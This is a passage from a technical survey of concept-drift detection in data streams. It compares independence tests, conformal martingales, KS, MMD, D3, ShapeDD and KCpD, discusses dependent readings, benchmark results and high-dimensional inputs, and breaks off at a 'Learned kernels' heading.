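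To test whether X and Y are independent, the method takes two successive pairs, (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂), and swaps their Y values. If X and Y are independent, the swapped pairs are as likely as the original pairs. The player therefore bets that the original pairs will look more dependent than the swapped pairs, according to a measure learned from earlier data.

This does not work if Y is a time stamp and the data arrive in order. Successive pairs then have neighbouring times, so each swap can only reveal a difference between neighbours. If the distribution changes once in 10,000 points, at most one of the 5,000 swaps involves both the old and the new distribution.

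The null hypothesis is also unsuitable for detecting drift. In its general form, it states that X and Y are independent at each moment, even if their distributions change over time. When one of these variables is the time stamp, the hypothesis is true whether or not there is drift, because the time stamp is a fixed number at any given moment and every variable is independent of a fixed number.

If an operator collects a whole batch before testing, an ordinary test is usually better than putting the pairs in random order and betting on them, because all the data are already available. In a simulation with 500 observations, Podkopaev and colleagues found that HSIC with a permutation test had more power than their sequential test.

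For a live stream, a test of exchangeability is a better fit. Data are exchangeable if every order is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The permutation test relies on the same property. A conformal test martingale tests it one point at a time:

1. Give the new point a score for how unusual it is compared with the data so far.
2. Turn its rank among all the scores into a p-value, breaking ties at random.
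3. Bet that the p-values will not be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be for exchangeable data.

One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125, which is enough for an alarm at α = 0.01.

Such a test uses the order of arrival and needs no time kernel, but the operator has to choose how to measure unusualness. For example, a fault that makes all readings more typical produces large p-values, and a bet on small p-values would miss it. New points also stop looking unusual once they make up a large part of the data.

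A long stable period also makes detection harder. With the simple bet above, the capital typically falls to a few billionths after 100 stable points, and an alarm then takes about 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row instead of three. More cautious bets lose less. The operator can also reset the capital to 1 each month. At α = 0.01, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 1% a month, even if the monitor checks after every point.

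### When successive readings are related

A test that assumes independent draws can mistake the similarity between neighbouring readings for drift. Shuffling the readings removes this similarity, so the shuffled series fluctuate faster than real data without drift, and their scores are too low for a fair comparison.

In the eight-reading example, suppose a sensor has no drift and reports A and B equally often in the long run, but each reading has a 90% probability of repeating the previous one. With a linear time kernel and a cut-off of 0.05, the test raises an alarm only for the six sequences that switch exactly once, after the third, fourth or fifth reading. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 16% for this sensor, compared with 6/256, or 2.3%, if the readings were independent.

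Longer windows do not solve the problem. For this sensor, the statistic behind the score has about nine times the variance estimated by shuffling, so with a large window and a cut-off of 0.01, the test raises a false alarm about 39% of the time. Conformal test martingales have the same weakness, because related readings are not exchangeable even without drift.

An operator can reduce the dependence by keeping only widely spaced readings. For this sensor, the correlation between readings 20 steps apart is only about 0.01, so keeping every twentieth reading makes shuffling almost safe, but it discards 95% of the data.

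An operator with many independent copies of the process can avoid the problem. With 500 identical machines, for example, the operator can take one reading from each at a random time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) proved in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that such readings are independent draws, so the ordinary test applies.

With only one machine, the operator can shuffle whole blocks of data, such as days, and keep the order within each block. This works if readings from different days are nearly independent and the window contains enough days.

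Diz-Castro and colleagues instead propose a "wild bootstrap" for HSIC on dependent data. It leaves the data in order and multiplies each point's contribution to the score by a random weight, giving neighbouring points similar weights. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies by chance when neighbours are related.

Their proof assumes that the pair (X, Y) is stationary, meaning that a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution whenever it starts. A time stamp always increases, so it is not stationary, and the proof does not cover using it as Y. The independence test in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding* (Ghoshal and Shao, 2026) also assumes that both series are stationary. An operator who uses either method with time stamps has to check the false-alarm rate on data known to be stable.

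Ghoshal and Shao also present a test for a change point, which suits the drift question better. The null hypothesis is that every reading has the same distribution. The test allows dependence between neighbouring readings as long as it fades quickly enough. It sets aside the first and last parts of the window, for example a tenth each. For every reading in between, it computes the average similarity to the first part minus the average similarity to the last part.

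If the distribution changes once, this difference shifts at the change point. The test looks for such a shift and divides its size by a measure of the series' fluctuations, which accounts for the dependence between neighbouring observations. The result can be compared with a fixed table, so shuffling is unnecessary. On quarterly growth in US gross national product from 1947 to 2002, the test gave a p-value of 0.01 and placed the change in the first quarter of 1979.

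But this test would miss a temporary fault if the first and last parts of the window have the same distribution, as in AABBBBAA. It also applies to a fixed window, so an operator who repeats it every hour still has to correct for repeated tests.

When readings depend on each other, it is also less clear what counts as drift. In *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, Hinder and colleagues describe a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes sign once, at a random time. Across many runs, half of the values are +1 at every moment, so the distribution never changes, but each individual run has an obvious jump.

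A single run also contains limited information about the distribution at each moment. If a stream consists of independent visits to a website, more visits per hour give a better estimate of that hour's distribution, but measuring one object's temperature every second instead of every minute adds very little information. A longer window adds information, but it also mixes data from before and after any change during that time.

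Hinder and colleagues therefore propose a different criterion for a single series, called consistency. The operator chooses a class of acceptable patterns, such as daily cycles or linear trends. The series is consistent if fitting one pattern from this class to the whole series works as well as fitting a separate one to each stretch. A regular daily cycle is then consistent, even though the readings depend on the time of day.

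To check this on noisy data, the operator fits the best pattern and computes the residuals, the differences between the readings and the fit. The operator then averages the residuals over k neighbouring readings, squares each average and takes the mean of the squares. Independent noise largely cancels out in the averages, while a lasting misfit remains. With noise of variance 1 and k = 25, the noise contributes 1/25 = 0.04. A leak that keeps the pressure half a unit below the fitted pattern contributes 0.5² = 0.25 for as long as it lasts.

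Unlike an independence test, this method requires the operator to know in advance which changes are acceptable. The theorem behind it also assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. If the noise varies slowly, it doesn't cancel out in the averages and can look like a change.

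## Choosing a detector for the kind of shift expected

With suitable kernels, an independence test can detect any change in the distribution, given enough data. A detector that assumes more about the change, for example that it happens all at once, can find it with fewer data points if the assumption is right. The best choice therefore depends on the shift the operator expects.

### Five alternatives to the independence test

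The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single feature. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values x, between the shares of the two samples that are at most x. If 30% of last month's payments were at most 20 euros and 55% of this month's are, the statistic is at least 0.25. Without drift, the statistic has the same distribution for all continuous data, so the operator can calculate the p-value without shuffling. For data with several features, operators usually test each feature separately and raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below the cut-off divided by the number of features. This method cannot detect a change that affects only how the features relate to each other.

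Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel to compare whole data points. For an old sample of points x and a new sample of points y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure the similarity within each sample, and the third measures the similarity between them. If both samples come from the same distribution, points resemble those in the other sample about as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the points between the two samples gives a p-value.

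*Unsupervised concept drift detection with a discriminative classifier* (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019) introduced D3, the discriminative drift detector, which trains a classifier to distinguish old points from new ones. D3 labels the older part of a sliding window 0 and the newer part 1, trains the classifier on some of the points, and measures its ROC-AUC on the rest. The ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random new point a higher score for being new than it gives a random old point. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot separate them. D3 raises an alarm when the ROC-AUC exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. Unlike a cut-off for a p-value, this threshold doesn't directly set the false-alarm rate.

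ShapeDD, the shape drift detector, computes the MMD between two adjacent windows of l points each as they slide along the stream. After an abrupt change, points from the new distribution gradually fill the recent window, and the distance rises in a straight line. It peaks after l points, when the recent window contains only new points and the older one only old points. The distance then falls as new points enter the older window, and returns to zero after 2l points. ShapeDD looks for this triangle and runs an MMD test only at its peak, where the boundary between the windows coincides with the change. It therefore runs few tests, each with nearly the best possible split point, but it detects changes late. With windows of 100 points, the peak comes 100 points after the change, and confirming that the distance has started to fall takes about another 100.

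Kernel change-point detection (KCpD) divides a stretch of data into consecutive segments so that the points within each segment are as similar as possible. It finds the best division for each number of segments and stops adding segments when another would barely reduce the scatter within them. For AABBBBAA and the equal-or-not kernel, the total scatter within segments is 4 without a split, 2.67 with the best single split and 0 with two splits, so KCpD would choose AA, BBBB and AA. It gives both the number of changes and their times. But the rule for choosing the number of segments is a heuristic, so KCpD doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate.

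### The 2019 benchmark

In their 2019 preprint, Hinder and colleagues compared SWIDD with four other detectors on two artificial streams. In the rotating hyperplane stream, the boundary between two classes rotates over time. In the SEA stream, a changing threshold on the features determines the class. HDDDM compares histograms of each feature. The kernel two-sample test is a variant of HDDDM that uses MMD instead of histograms.

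| Detector | F1, hyperplane | F1, SEA | Time, hyperplane | Time, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIDD | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.59 s | 3.61 s |
| Kernel two-sample test | 1.00 | 0.22 | 5.74 s | 19.87 s |
| HDDDM | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.02 s | 0.03 s |
| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.12 s | 0.14 s |
| DDM | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |

SWIDD was the only detector to score above 0.5 on both streams. The kernel two-sample test had a perfect score on the hyperplane stream but the second-worst score on SEA, which suggests that its windows or split points suited one stream much better than the other.

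These figures are weak evidence because each is a mean over only three runs, and the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. F1 is also sensitive to single alarms when a stream contains few drifts. With three drifts, one false alarm lowers a perfect score to 0.86, a drop equal to the difference between the top two detectors on the hyperplane.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about monitoring without labels. In the standard versions of both streams, only the rule that maps inputs to labels changes. A detector given only the inputs could not detect this change, so SWIDD and the kernel test presumably received the labels too.

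According to the abstract of the 2020 ICML paper by Hinder and colleagues, DAWIDD was fairly robust across different types of drift in experiments. The group's 2024 survey shows DAWIDD's strengths and weaknesses in more detail because it varies one property of the drift at a time.

### A controlled comparison

For the survey, Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 750 points from three artificial data sets with two features each:

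- **Shifted square:** The points are spread evenly over a square, which moves along its diagonal.
- **Flipped correlation:** The two features are normally distributed and correlated, and the correlation changes sign.
- **Rotated squares:** The points come from two overlapping squares, and the whole arrangement turns by 90 degrees.

By default, each stream had one abrupt drift at a random time between points 100 and 650, plus three added noise features. The researchers divided the streams into chunks of 150 or 250 points, overlapping by 100 points, and ran each set-up 500 times. The two-sample detectors (KS, MMD and D3) split each chunk in the middle, while DAWIDD tested the whole chunk for independence, using 2,500 shuffles.

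ROC-AUC was again the measure, this time of how well the detectors' scores separated chunks with drift from chunks without it. The comparison therefore does not depend on any alarm threshold. A high value shows that a good threshold exists, but an operator still has to find it.

#### Weak drift

Every detector improved as the drift became stronger. ShapeDD did particularly well on weak drifts. DAWIDD and KCpD also did quite well, though KCpD needed stronger drifts. A version of KCpD that was given the whole stream at once beat all the detectors that could run live, but ShapeDD came close.

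ShapeDD uses the same distance as the plain MMD detector. Its advantage comes from estimating the time of the change and testing there, while the MMD detector always splits the chunk in the middle. DAWIDD doesn't need a split, but it allows for many patterns over time, and Hinder and colleagues say it therefore needs more data. ShapeDD allows for only one pattern, and the default streams contained exactly that pattern.

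The set-up may also have helped ShapeDD. ShapeDD ran on the complete stream, and the researchers then took its lowest score within each chunk. Its windows could therefore include points outside the chunk, whereas DAWIDD used only the 150 or 250 points inside it. This matters most when the change is close to the edge of a chunk.

D3's results depended on its classifier. Logistic regression, which separates old from new points with a straight boundary, did better on the simpler data, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better on more complex data.

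#### Drift only in the correlation between features

In the flipped-correlation and rotated-squares data, each feature has the same distribution before and after the drift. In practice, this could happen when two sensors that used to rise and fall together start moving in opposite directions, while each sensor's readings still look normal.

KS scored close to chance on both data sets, as expected of a test that checks each feature separately. D3 with a random forest had similar trouble because its trees split on one feature at a time. When only the relation between the features has changed, no single split separates old from new points, so a tree has to make an unhelpful first split before a second one can reveal the difference. The kernel-based methods (MMD, ShapeDD, KCpD and DAWIDD) didn't have this problem.

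Logistic regression cannot detect a flipped correlation, however much data it receives. Any weighted sum of the two features has a normal distribution with the same mean before and after the change; only its spread can differ. A random new point is as likely to have the higher sum as a random old point, so the ROC-AUC is 0.5. In a separate comparison of four classifiers for D3, a nearest-neighbour classifier was the best on the flipped correlation and the worst on the shifted square.

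This is the clearest result in the survey, because the arithmetic and the experiment lead to the same conclusion. Feature-wise tests miss such drifts, so an operator who uses them has to either accept this or add a detector that uses all features together. One suggested remedy is to test random combinations of features, but according to the survey this might not work well in practice.

#### Several drifts in one window

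Hinder and colleagues also increased the number of changes by alternating the stream between two distributions. All detectors performed worse, including the version of KCpD that received the entire stream, even though KCpD is designed to find several changes.

ShapeDD has difficulty detecting faults that are much shorter than its windows. Suppose each window is 100 points long and a fault lasts 25 points. The fault never fills more than a quarter of either window, so the distance between the windows reaches only 25% of the value it would have after a lasting change. The distance also forms two low plateaus, one while the fault is in the recent window and one while it is in the older window, instead of the single triangle that a lasting change produces.

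When several drifts are likely, the survey recommends DAWIDD and other methods that analyse a whole block of data. This is sound because these methods don't assume a single "before" and "after". But DAWIDD also lost accuracy, and it can miss a temporary change completely if its time kernel is too wide, as in the AABBBBAA example.

#### An unknown split point

In another experiment, KS, MMD and D3 detected shift much better and more reliably in 250-point windows of the shifted-square data when they were given the true split point instead of a random one.

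Splitting the window at the wrong point mixes old and new data in one part, which reduces the difference between the two parts. If the change comes after point 200 of a 250-point window and the detector splits at point 125, the second part contains 75 old points and 50 new ones. The MMD between the underlying distributions of the two parts is only 40% of its full value. If the operator knows the date of a possible change, a simple two-sample test split at that date is hard to improve on. Otherwise, ShapeDD can search for the split.

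#### Anomaly scores

The survey also tested a popular shortcut, which is to train a model of normal data, score how unusual each new point is, and look for a change in the scores. The models included isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and several density estimates, each trained on the first 100 points. They performed so poorly that the researchers raised the default strength of the drift from 0.125 to 0.5 for this experiment. The survey advises against using such methods for monitoring. Like the error rate, an anomaly score reduces each point to one number, and a distribution can change without changing that number. For example, new points that move from one common region to another don't look unusual.

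### What changes when the drift is gradual

Every drift in these experiments was abrupt, so the ranking may not hold for slower changes. The most obvious concern is ShapeDD, because the triangle it looks for appears only after an abrupt change. Suppose ShapeDD uses windows of 100 points, and the probability that a point comes from the new distribution rises steadily from 0 to 1. If this transition takes 100 points, the peak distance is 75% of what it would be after an abrupt change. It falls to 50% for a transition of 200 points and 25% for one of 400. If the transition takes more than 200 points, the distance also reaches a plateau instead of a peak, so noise largely determines where ShapeDD runs its test.

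In principle, an independence test does not have this difficulty. To see how much this matters in the phone example, suppose the share of phone users rises from 50% to 60%, either abruptly in the middle of the window or steadily throughout it. The table gives the approximate number of users the window must contain for 80% power at a cut-off of 0.01.

| Change | Two-sample test, split in the middle | Independence test, linear time kernel |
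|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 1,160 | 1,540 |
| Steady | 4,630 | 3,470 |

Both tests need more data to detect the steady rise than the abrupt change. The two-sample test needs a quarter less data than the independence test for the abrupt change, but the independence test needs a quarter less for the steady rise. During the steady rise, the average difference between the two halves of the data is only half of the total change, and the two-sample test doesn't use the trend within each half, which the independence test can use.

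This calculation gives independence tests only a moderate advantage for gradual drift, assuming a time kernel that suits the change. An experiment with real, high-dimensional data would be stronger evidence, but neither the survey nor the 2019 benchmark tested DAWIDD or SWIDD on drifts designed to be gradual.

Error-based detectors have been tested on gradual drift. In the comparison by Iovine and colleagues, the data sets with gradual drift mostly had the worst scores, and those with abrupt drift the best. On one gradual stream, they combined three detectors (ADWIN, DDM and CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time) with three classifiers, and the nine combinations missed between 20% and 80% of the drifts.

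Part of the gap in the main comparison may come from the scoring. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a fixed number of points after the drift began, however long the transition took. A detector that raised an alarm only once a slow change was large enough to matter could therefore score the same as one that missed the change.

The choice of reference data can matter more than the choice of statistic. During a steady transition of 1,000 points, two adjacent windows of 100 points never differ by more than 10% of the total change, but a fixed window from before the transition differs from the newest data by the full amount once the transition ends. An operator who expects sensors to age slowly should therefore keep a sample from the time of installation and compare new data with it, using MMD or another two-sample test. Harmless changes, such as the seasons, also add to the difference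 from a fixed sample, so the reference data should cover them.

### Independent tests on real streams

The Bielefeld group developed both DAWIDD and ShapeDD and ran the experiments that compare them. The artificial data sets in those experiments are simple by design, and in its survey the group calls its findings a starting point. Results from other groups are therefore a useful check.

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) found 61 publications on detecting drift without labels. Only ten described a detector that met their criteria, which included handling data with several features and being described precisely enough to program. They rejected two of the ten as too slow and one as too dependent on chance, then tested the other seven on 11 real data streams. The seven included D3 but not DAWIDD, ShapeDD or MMD.

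Only one of the streams had known drift times together with stable periods in between, so it was the only one on which they could count missed drifts and false alarms. It contains 52,848 recordings of insects' wing beats in a trap. Temperature affects how fast the insects beat their wings, and ordering the recordings by temperature produced five abrupt drifts. Lukats and colleagues combined three measures into the mean time ratio:

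(points between false alarms / points until detection) · (1 − share of drifts missed).

The table shows each detector at the setting with its highest ratio.

| Detector | Method | Points between false alarms | Points until detection | Drifts missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Classifier for old and new points | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | Bayesian test of each feature | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
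| SPLL | Likelihood under a mixture of normal distributions | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Tests within clusters | 2,328 | 220 | 0% | 10.6 |
| OCDD | Share of outliers | 3,348 | 340 | 20% | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference between windows | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Standard deviation of each feature | 1,446 | 248 | 20% | 4.7 |

D3 has by far the best ratio, but it missed three of the five drifts. It scored well because it raised few false alarms and detected the other two drifts quickly. BNDM found all five, with roughly ten false alarms over the whole stream. BNDM would be the better choice for an operator looking for dangerous faults, even though its ratio is only a third of D3's.

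BNDM's result also qualifies the survey's warning about feature-wise tests. BNDM tests one feature at a time, so it would not detect a change only in the correlations between features. But a change in temperature probably affects many individual features of the recordings, which a feature-wise test can detect. Such tests are reasonable when the expected cause, such as a rise in temperature or a miscalibrated sensor, acts on the features directly.

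The table's results are optimistic for all seven detectors because they come from the best of the many settings that Lukats and colleagues tried for each. An operator without known drift times couldn't identify those settings by comparing results. Poor settings can make a detector useless. Across all streams, UDetect raised no alarm in 45% of its runs, and BNDM raised alarms at regular intervals, regardless of the data, in 28%. D3 had such failures in only 7% of its runs. Seven of its settings also achieved a better ratio than any other detector's best, so its first place doesn't depend on a single setting.

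On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors by their effect on a classifier, which hardly separated them. Even on the stream with known drifts, the classifier's best accuracy with each detector was between 65.4% and 66.6%, although the detectors' ratios differed by a factor of more than 20. Retraining more often usually raised accuracy up to a point, whether or not the alarms were correct. A second measure, the gain in accuracy per alarm, was instead biased towards detectors that raised few alarms.

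The study doesn't settle the question of gradual drift either. Its streams with gradual and incremental drift have no stable periods, so every alarm is correct in some sense and there is no way to count false alarms.

### Trying detectors on the operator's own data

Since no published ranking covers every kind of shift, an operator should test a few candidates before relying on one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* describes how to do this with real data by inserting artificial drifts into an existing stream at known times. The drifts change how common the classes are, swap class labels, permute features or filter the data by a feature's values, and each is either abrupt or gradual.

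*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) uses a design that is easy to copy for a single feature. It simulates 30 days of monitoring on census income data, with daily batches of 50 to 500 people. Some runs have no drift, to measure false alarms, and others shift the age feature by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, to show how large a shift has to be before a detector finds it.

For such a trial, an operator could start with the detector the table lists for the expected shift. The last column shows how directly the experiments and calculations above support each choice.

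| Expected shift | Detector to try first | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abrupt change at an unknown time | ShapeDD | It finds the split point and runs few tests | Moderate: 500 runs per set-up, but on artificial data and by its developers |
| A change at a known time | MMD, split at that time | The test can use the full difference between old and new data | Strong: follows from the arithmetic, and the split-point experiment agrees |
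| A change in individual features | KS or another feature-wise test | It is fast and shows which feature changed | Moderate: BNDM found all five drifts on one real stream |
| A change only in how features relate | MMD, ShapeDD or DAWIDD | Their kernels compare all features together | Strong against KS, which cannot detect it; moderate for the ranking of the others |
| Several changes in one window | DAWIDD with a narrow time kernel | It doesn't need a single split point | Weak to moderate: all detectors did worse in the experiment |
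| A slow change within one window | DAWIDD with a wide time kernel | It can use the trend over the whole window | Weak: supported by calculation, without a direct experiment |
| A slow change over many windows | MMD with a fixed reference window | Small differences add up over time | Weak to moderate: follows from the arithmetic, without a direct experiment |
| Past changes in a stored record | KCpD on the whole record | It estimates the number and times of the changes | Moderate for one change, weak for several |

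## Handling high-dimensional inputs

The streams in the survey's comparison of detectors had five features by default. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, and a neural network may represent each input with several hundred numbers. Drift in a few features becomes harder to detect as the number of unchanged features grows. Kernel tests then tend to miss the drift, while tests that check each feature separately find chance differences.

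### How unchanged features weaken a kernel test

A kernel test can detect drift only if some pairs of points are more alike than others. With many independent features, all pairs become about equally alike. Suppose each point has d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. The squared distance between two points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). If the median rule sets the bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel gives a typical pair a similarity of 0.37. With 100 features, about two thirds of all pairs have similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. With 10,000 features, the range is 0.363 to 0.373, and a change in one feature hardly affects a pair's similarity.

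High dimensionality can also make simpler scores useless. In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) studied a detector that counts points more than three standard deviations from the centre of every known cluster. A normal point with d features typically lies about √d standard deviations from its cluster's centre. With 36 features that distance is about six, so the detector counts nearly every point as unusual, with or without drift. Its ROC-AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, on data sets with 36 and 64 features. Using a radius that contains 99% of normal points, which is 9.7 standard deviations for 64 features, raised the ROC-AUC to 1.00 and 0.89 respectively.

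Kernel tests have no such easy fix, because the median rule already adapts the bandwidth to the number of features. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue against a common belief that these tests work well in high dimensions. The belief comes partly from the fact that the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of features. But the true MMD shrinks as features are added, so it becomes harder to distinguish from zero. The belief also comes from simulations that shift the mean of every feature, which makes the total difference between the distributions grow with each added feature.

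For a fairer comparison, Reddi and colleagues kept the total difference constant, for example by shifting the mean of only one feature. The power of MMD then fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. For normal data, a Gaussian kernel with the median rule, and a small shift of δ standard deviations,

MMD² ≈ δ² / (e · (d + 2)).

Going from 98 to 998 features therefore cuts MMD² to a tenth. With much smaller bandwidths, MMD² shrinks exponentially. The median rule isn't always best. For one family of heavier-tailed distributions, the best bandwidth was proportional to the number of features, d, instead of √d, but MMD² still fell in proportion to 1/d.

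Chance fluctuations in MMD² also shrink as the number of features, d, grows, but only in proportion to 1/√d. The number of points must therefore grow in proportion to √d to keep the same power against a shift in one feature's mean, so a hundred times as many features require ten times as many points.

Independence tests also lose power as vectors grow longer. Reddi and colleagues found this for distance correlation, a rescaled distance covariance, when they tested it on pairs of vectors with a fixed amount of dependence. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, proved that HSIC between two long vectors is approximately proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between their individual features, so HSIC detects little except linear dependence.

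The theorem assumes that the dimensions of both vectors grow. Time has only one dimension, but part of the argument still applies. When all similarities are nearly equal, the Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one, as it does with a very large bandwidth. HSIC then mainly detects changes in the features' means. The test may need far more data to detect that a sensor has become noisier while keeping the same average, or that the correlation between two features has reversed.

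Zhu and colleagues propose computing HSIC for each feature separately and adding up the scores, which had more power in their simulations. To detect drift, an operator can compute HSIC between each feature and time, add up the results, and test the total by shuffling the time stamps for all features together. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of features. It can detect a change in the distribution of any one feature, but not a change that affects only how features relate to each other.

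### Testing many features at once

Suppose an operator tests 100 independent features, each at a cut-off of 0.05. Without drift, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off for each feature to 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps that probability at or below 5%.

The correction reduces power. Suppose a window has 125 points before a known change and 125 after it, and the mean of one feature rises by half a standard deviation. The table compares the power of separate tests of each feature's mean with that of a joint test that sums the squared differences in means. With many features, the joint test is close to a kernel test.

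| Number of features | Power of separate tests with Bonferroni | Power of joint test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 87% | 78% |
| 100 | 68% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 10% |

The joint test loses more power than the separate tests because it adds the noise of every unchanged feature to its score. An independence test with a linear-time kernel on the joint data does slightly worse, and its power falls from 93% with one feature to 21% with 100.

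A joint test is better than separate tests at detecting a small shift in every feature. If each of 100 features shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, the joint test has a power of 28%, while the separate tests have a power of 10%. Separate tests are better at detecting a shift in a single feature, such as one caused by a broken sensor.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are. A permutation test on the highest of the features' scores accounts for the correlation, just as it accounts for a search over several bandwidths. It also needs fewer shuffles, because testing 1,000 features with Bonferroni takes at least 19,999 shuffles for any p-value to reach the cut-off of 0.00005.

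Correcting for multiple tests does not prevent false alarms if one column always differs from the reference. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They compared 50 successive parts of the table with a fixed reference sample, using 11 columns. KS tests with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm for all 50 parts, including those before the drift. Two columns of identification numbers differed from the reference in every part, with a KS statistic of about 0.20, while the inserted drift produced a statistic of only 0.06.

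A faster version of MMD did much better on the same data. It turns each row into 200 numbers whose averages approximate the kernel comparison, so computing time grows with the number of rows instead of its square. It detected strong drifts in 80% of the affected parts and raised false alarms in 3% of the others, using a cut-off set on drift-free data. It detected none of the weak drifts, which changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

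### The survey's experiment with noise features

Hinder and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by adding noise features to their three artificial data sets, each with two drifting features. Every detector got worse, including DAWIDD, the only one that tests whether data and time are independent. The performance of KS quickly became unacceptable.

The performance of D3 with a random forest also declined, most steeply on the flipped correlation. This surprised the researchers because decision trees can in principle ignore irrelevant features. Of the classifiers they compared for D3, nearest-neighbour, which cannot select features, did best on two of the three data sets in high dimensions.

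A separate test showed what kind of error caused the decline. It used 250 points from the shifted square, with the drift at a known point in the middle, and repeated each comparison 500 times with and without drift:

- With MMD and D3, the scores without drift stayed the same, but windows with drift looked less and less like drift. These detectors would miss more drifts.
- With KS, the scores for windows with drift stayed the same, but windows without drift increasingly looked like drift. This detector would raise more false alarms.

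The KS result is expected from the smallest uncorrected p-value. Without drift, the median of this value is 0.13 for five independent features and 0.007 for 100. A Bonferroni correction would prevent the extra false alarms, but the detector would miss more drifts. The correction would not improve the ROC-AUC, because it applies equally to windows with and without drift.

The survey's result seems to contradict the table above, where separate tests did better than a joint one. The KS test probably explains part of the difference. If points spread evenly between 0 and 1 all move up by 0.125, their mean rises by 0.43 standard deviations, which a test of means detects easily with 125 points on each side. But the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is just 0.125, and the KS test raises an alarm only when the observed gap reaches 0.17 for a single feature, or 0.26 after a Bonferroni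 correction for 100 features.

Hinder and colleagues advise against feature-wise detectors for high-dimensional data if false alarms are a serious concern. They also recommend selecting or constructing suitable features before testing.

### Reducing the inputs, and what each reduction can hide

If data and time are independent, any fixed function of the data is also independent of time. An operator can therefore reduce each input to a few numbers and test those without raising the false-alarm rate. But the reduction can remove evidence of drift, so a test on the reduced data may miss changes in the inputs.

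The function has to stay fixed, because if the operator updates a neural network halfway through the window, its outputs can change even if the inputs have not. The reference data should also exclude the network's training data, because a network is often more confident about examples it was trained on.

#### The model's own outputs

A classifier's class probabilities are the most convenient reduction, since the model computes them anyway. They work well for label shift. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with flu and 20% of the others. If the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 20%, the share of flagged patients rises from 27% to 34%. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) builds on an earlier result showing that every label shift changes the distribution of predictions if the model's confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this only requires the model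 to flag the two groups at different rates.

Other drifts can leave a model's scores unchanged. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income minus debt. If every applicant's income and debt both rise by 5,000 euros, every score stays the same. A test on income alone could detect this change, but a test on the scores cannot, even though the risk of default may well have changed.

#### Embeddings from a trained network

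An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input just before its final classification step. It usually contains more information than the class probabilities, but training can remove details that don't help with the task. For example, developers often train image models on randomly brightened and darkened images so that lighting doesn't affect the predictions. The embedding may then hardly change when a factory lamp starts to fail.

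#### Principal components and autoencoders

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If two thermometers in the same room always agree closely, their first principal component is essentially their average. If one then starts to read a degree too high and the other a degree too low, the average stays the same, and a test on that component misses both faults. In *Failing Loudly*, 32 components kept about 80% of the variance in one set of images, so a test on those components would miss any drift confined to the discarded directions.

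An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. *A Method to Benchmark High-Dimensional Process Drift Detection* (Wolf and Windisch, 2024) reports that engineers increasingly use autoencoders on sensor curves from manufacturing and apply tests such as KS or MMD to the compressed data. Because training minimises the average reconstruction error, the network may drop small details, such as a scratch that covers only a few pixels in an image.

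#### Random projections

A random projection is a sum of features with random weights. Sparse versions set most weights to zero to save computation, and usually include each of d features with probability 1/√d. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so each projection uses about 28 of them. With 32 projections, about 31% of the pixels appear in none, and drift confined to those pixels can't be detected from the projections. Each pixel that appears in a projection is mixed with about 27 others. If the pixels are independent and vary equally, a shift of one standard deviation in one pixel shifts the projection by 0.19 standard deviations.

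Testing projections can also reveal drifts that tests on single features miss. Pullu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of artificial streams in which only the rule mapping inputs to labels changed. In two of the five stream families, KS tests on individual columns missed every drift, while KS tests on random combinations of the columns, including the label, detected them all. When they instead moved the windows along the streams, the projections succeeded only partially.

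#### Learned kernels

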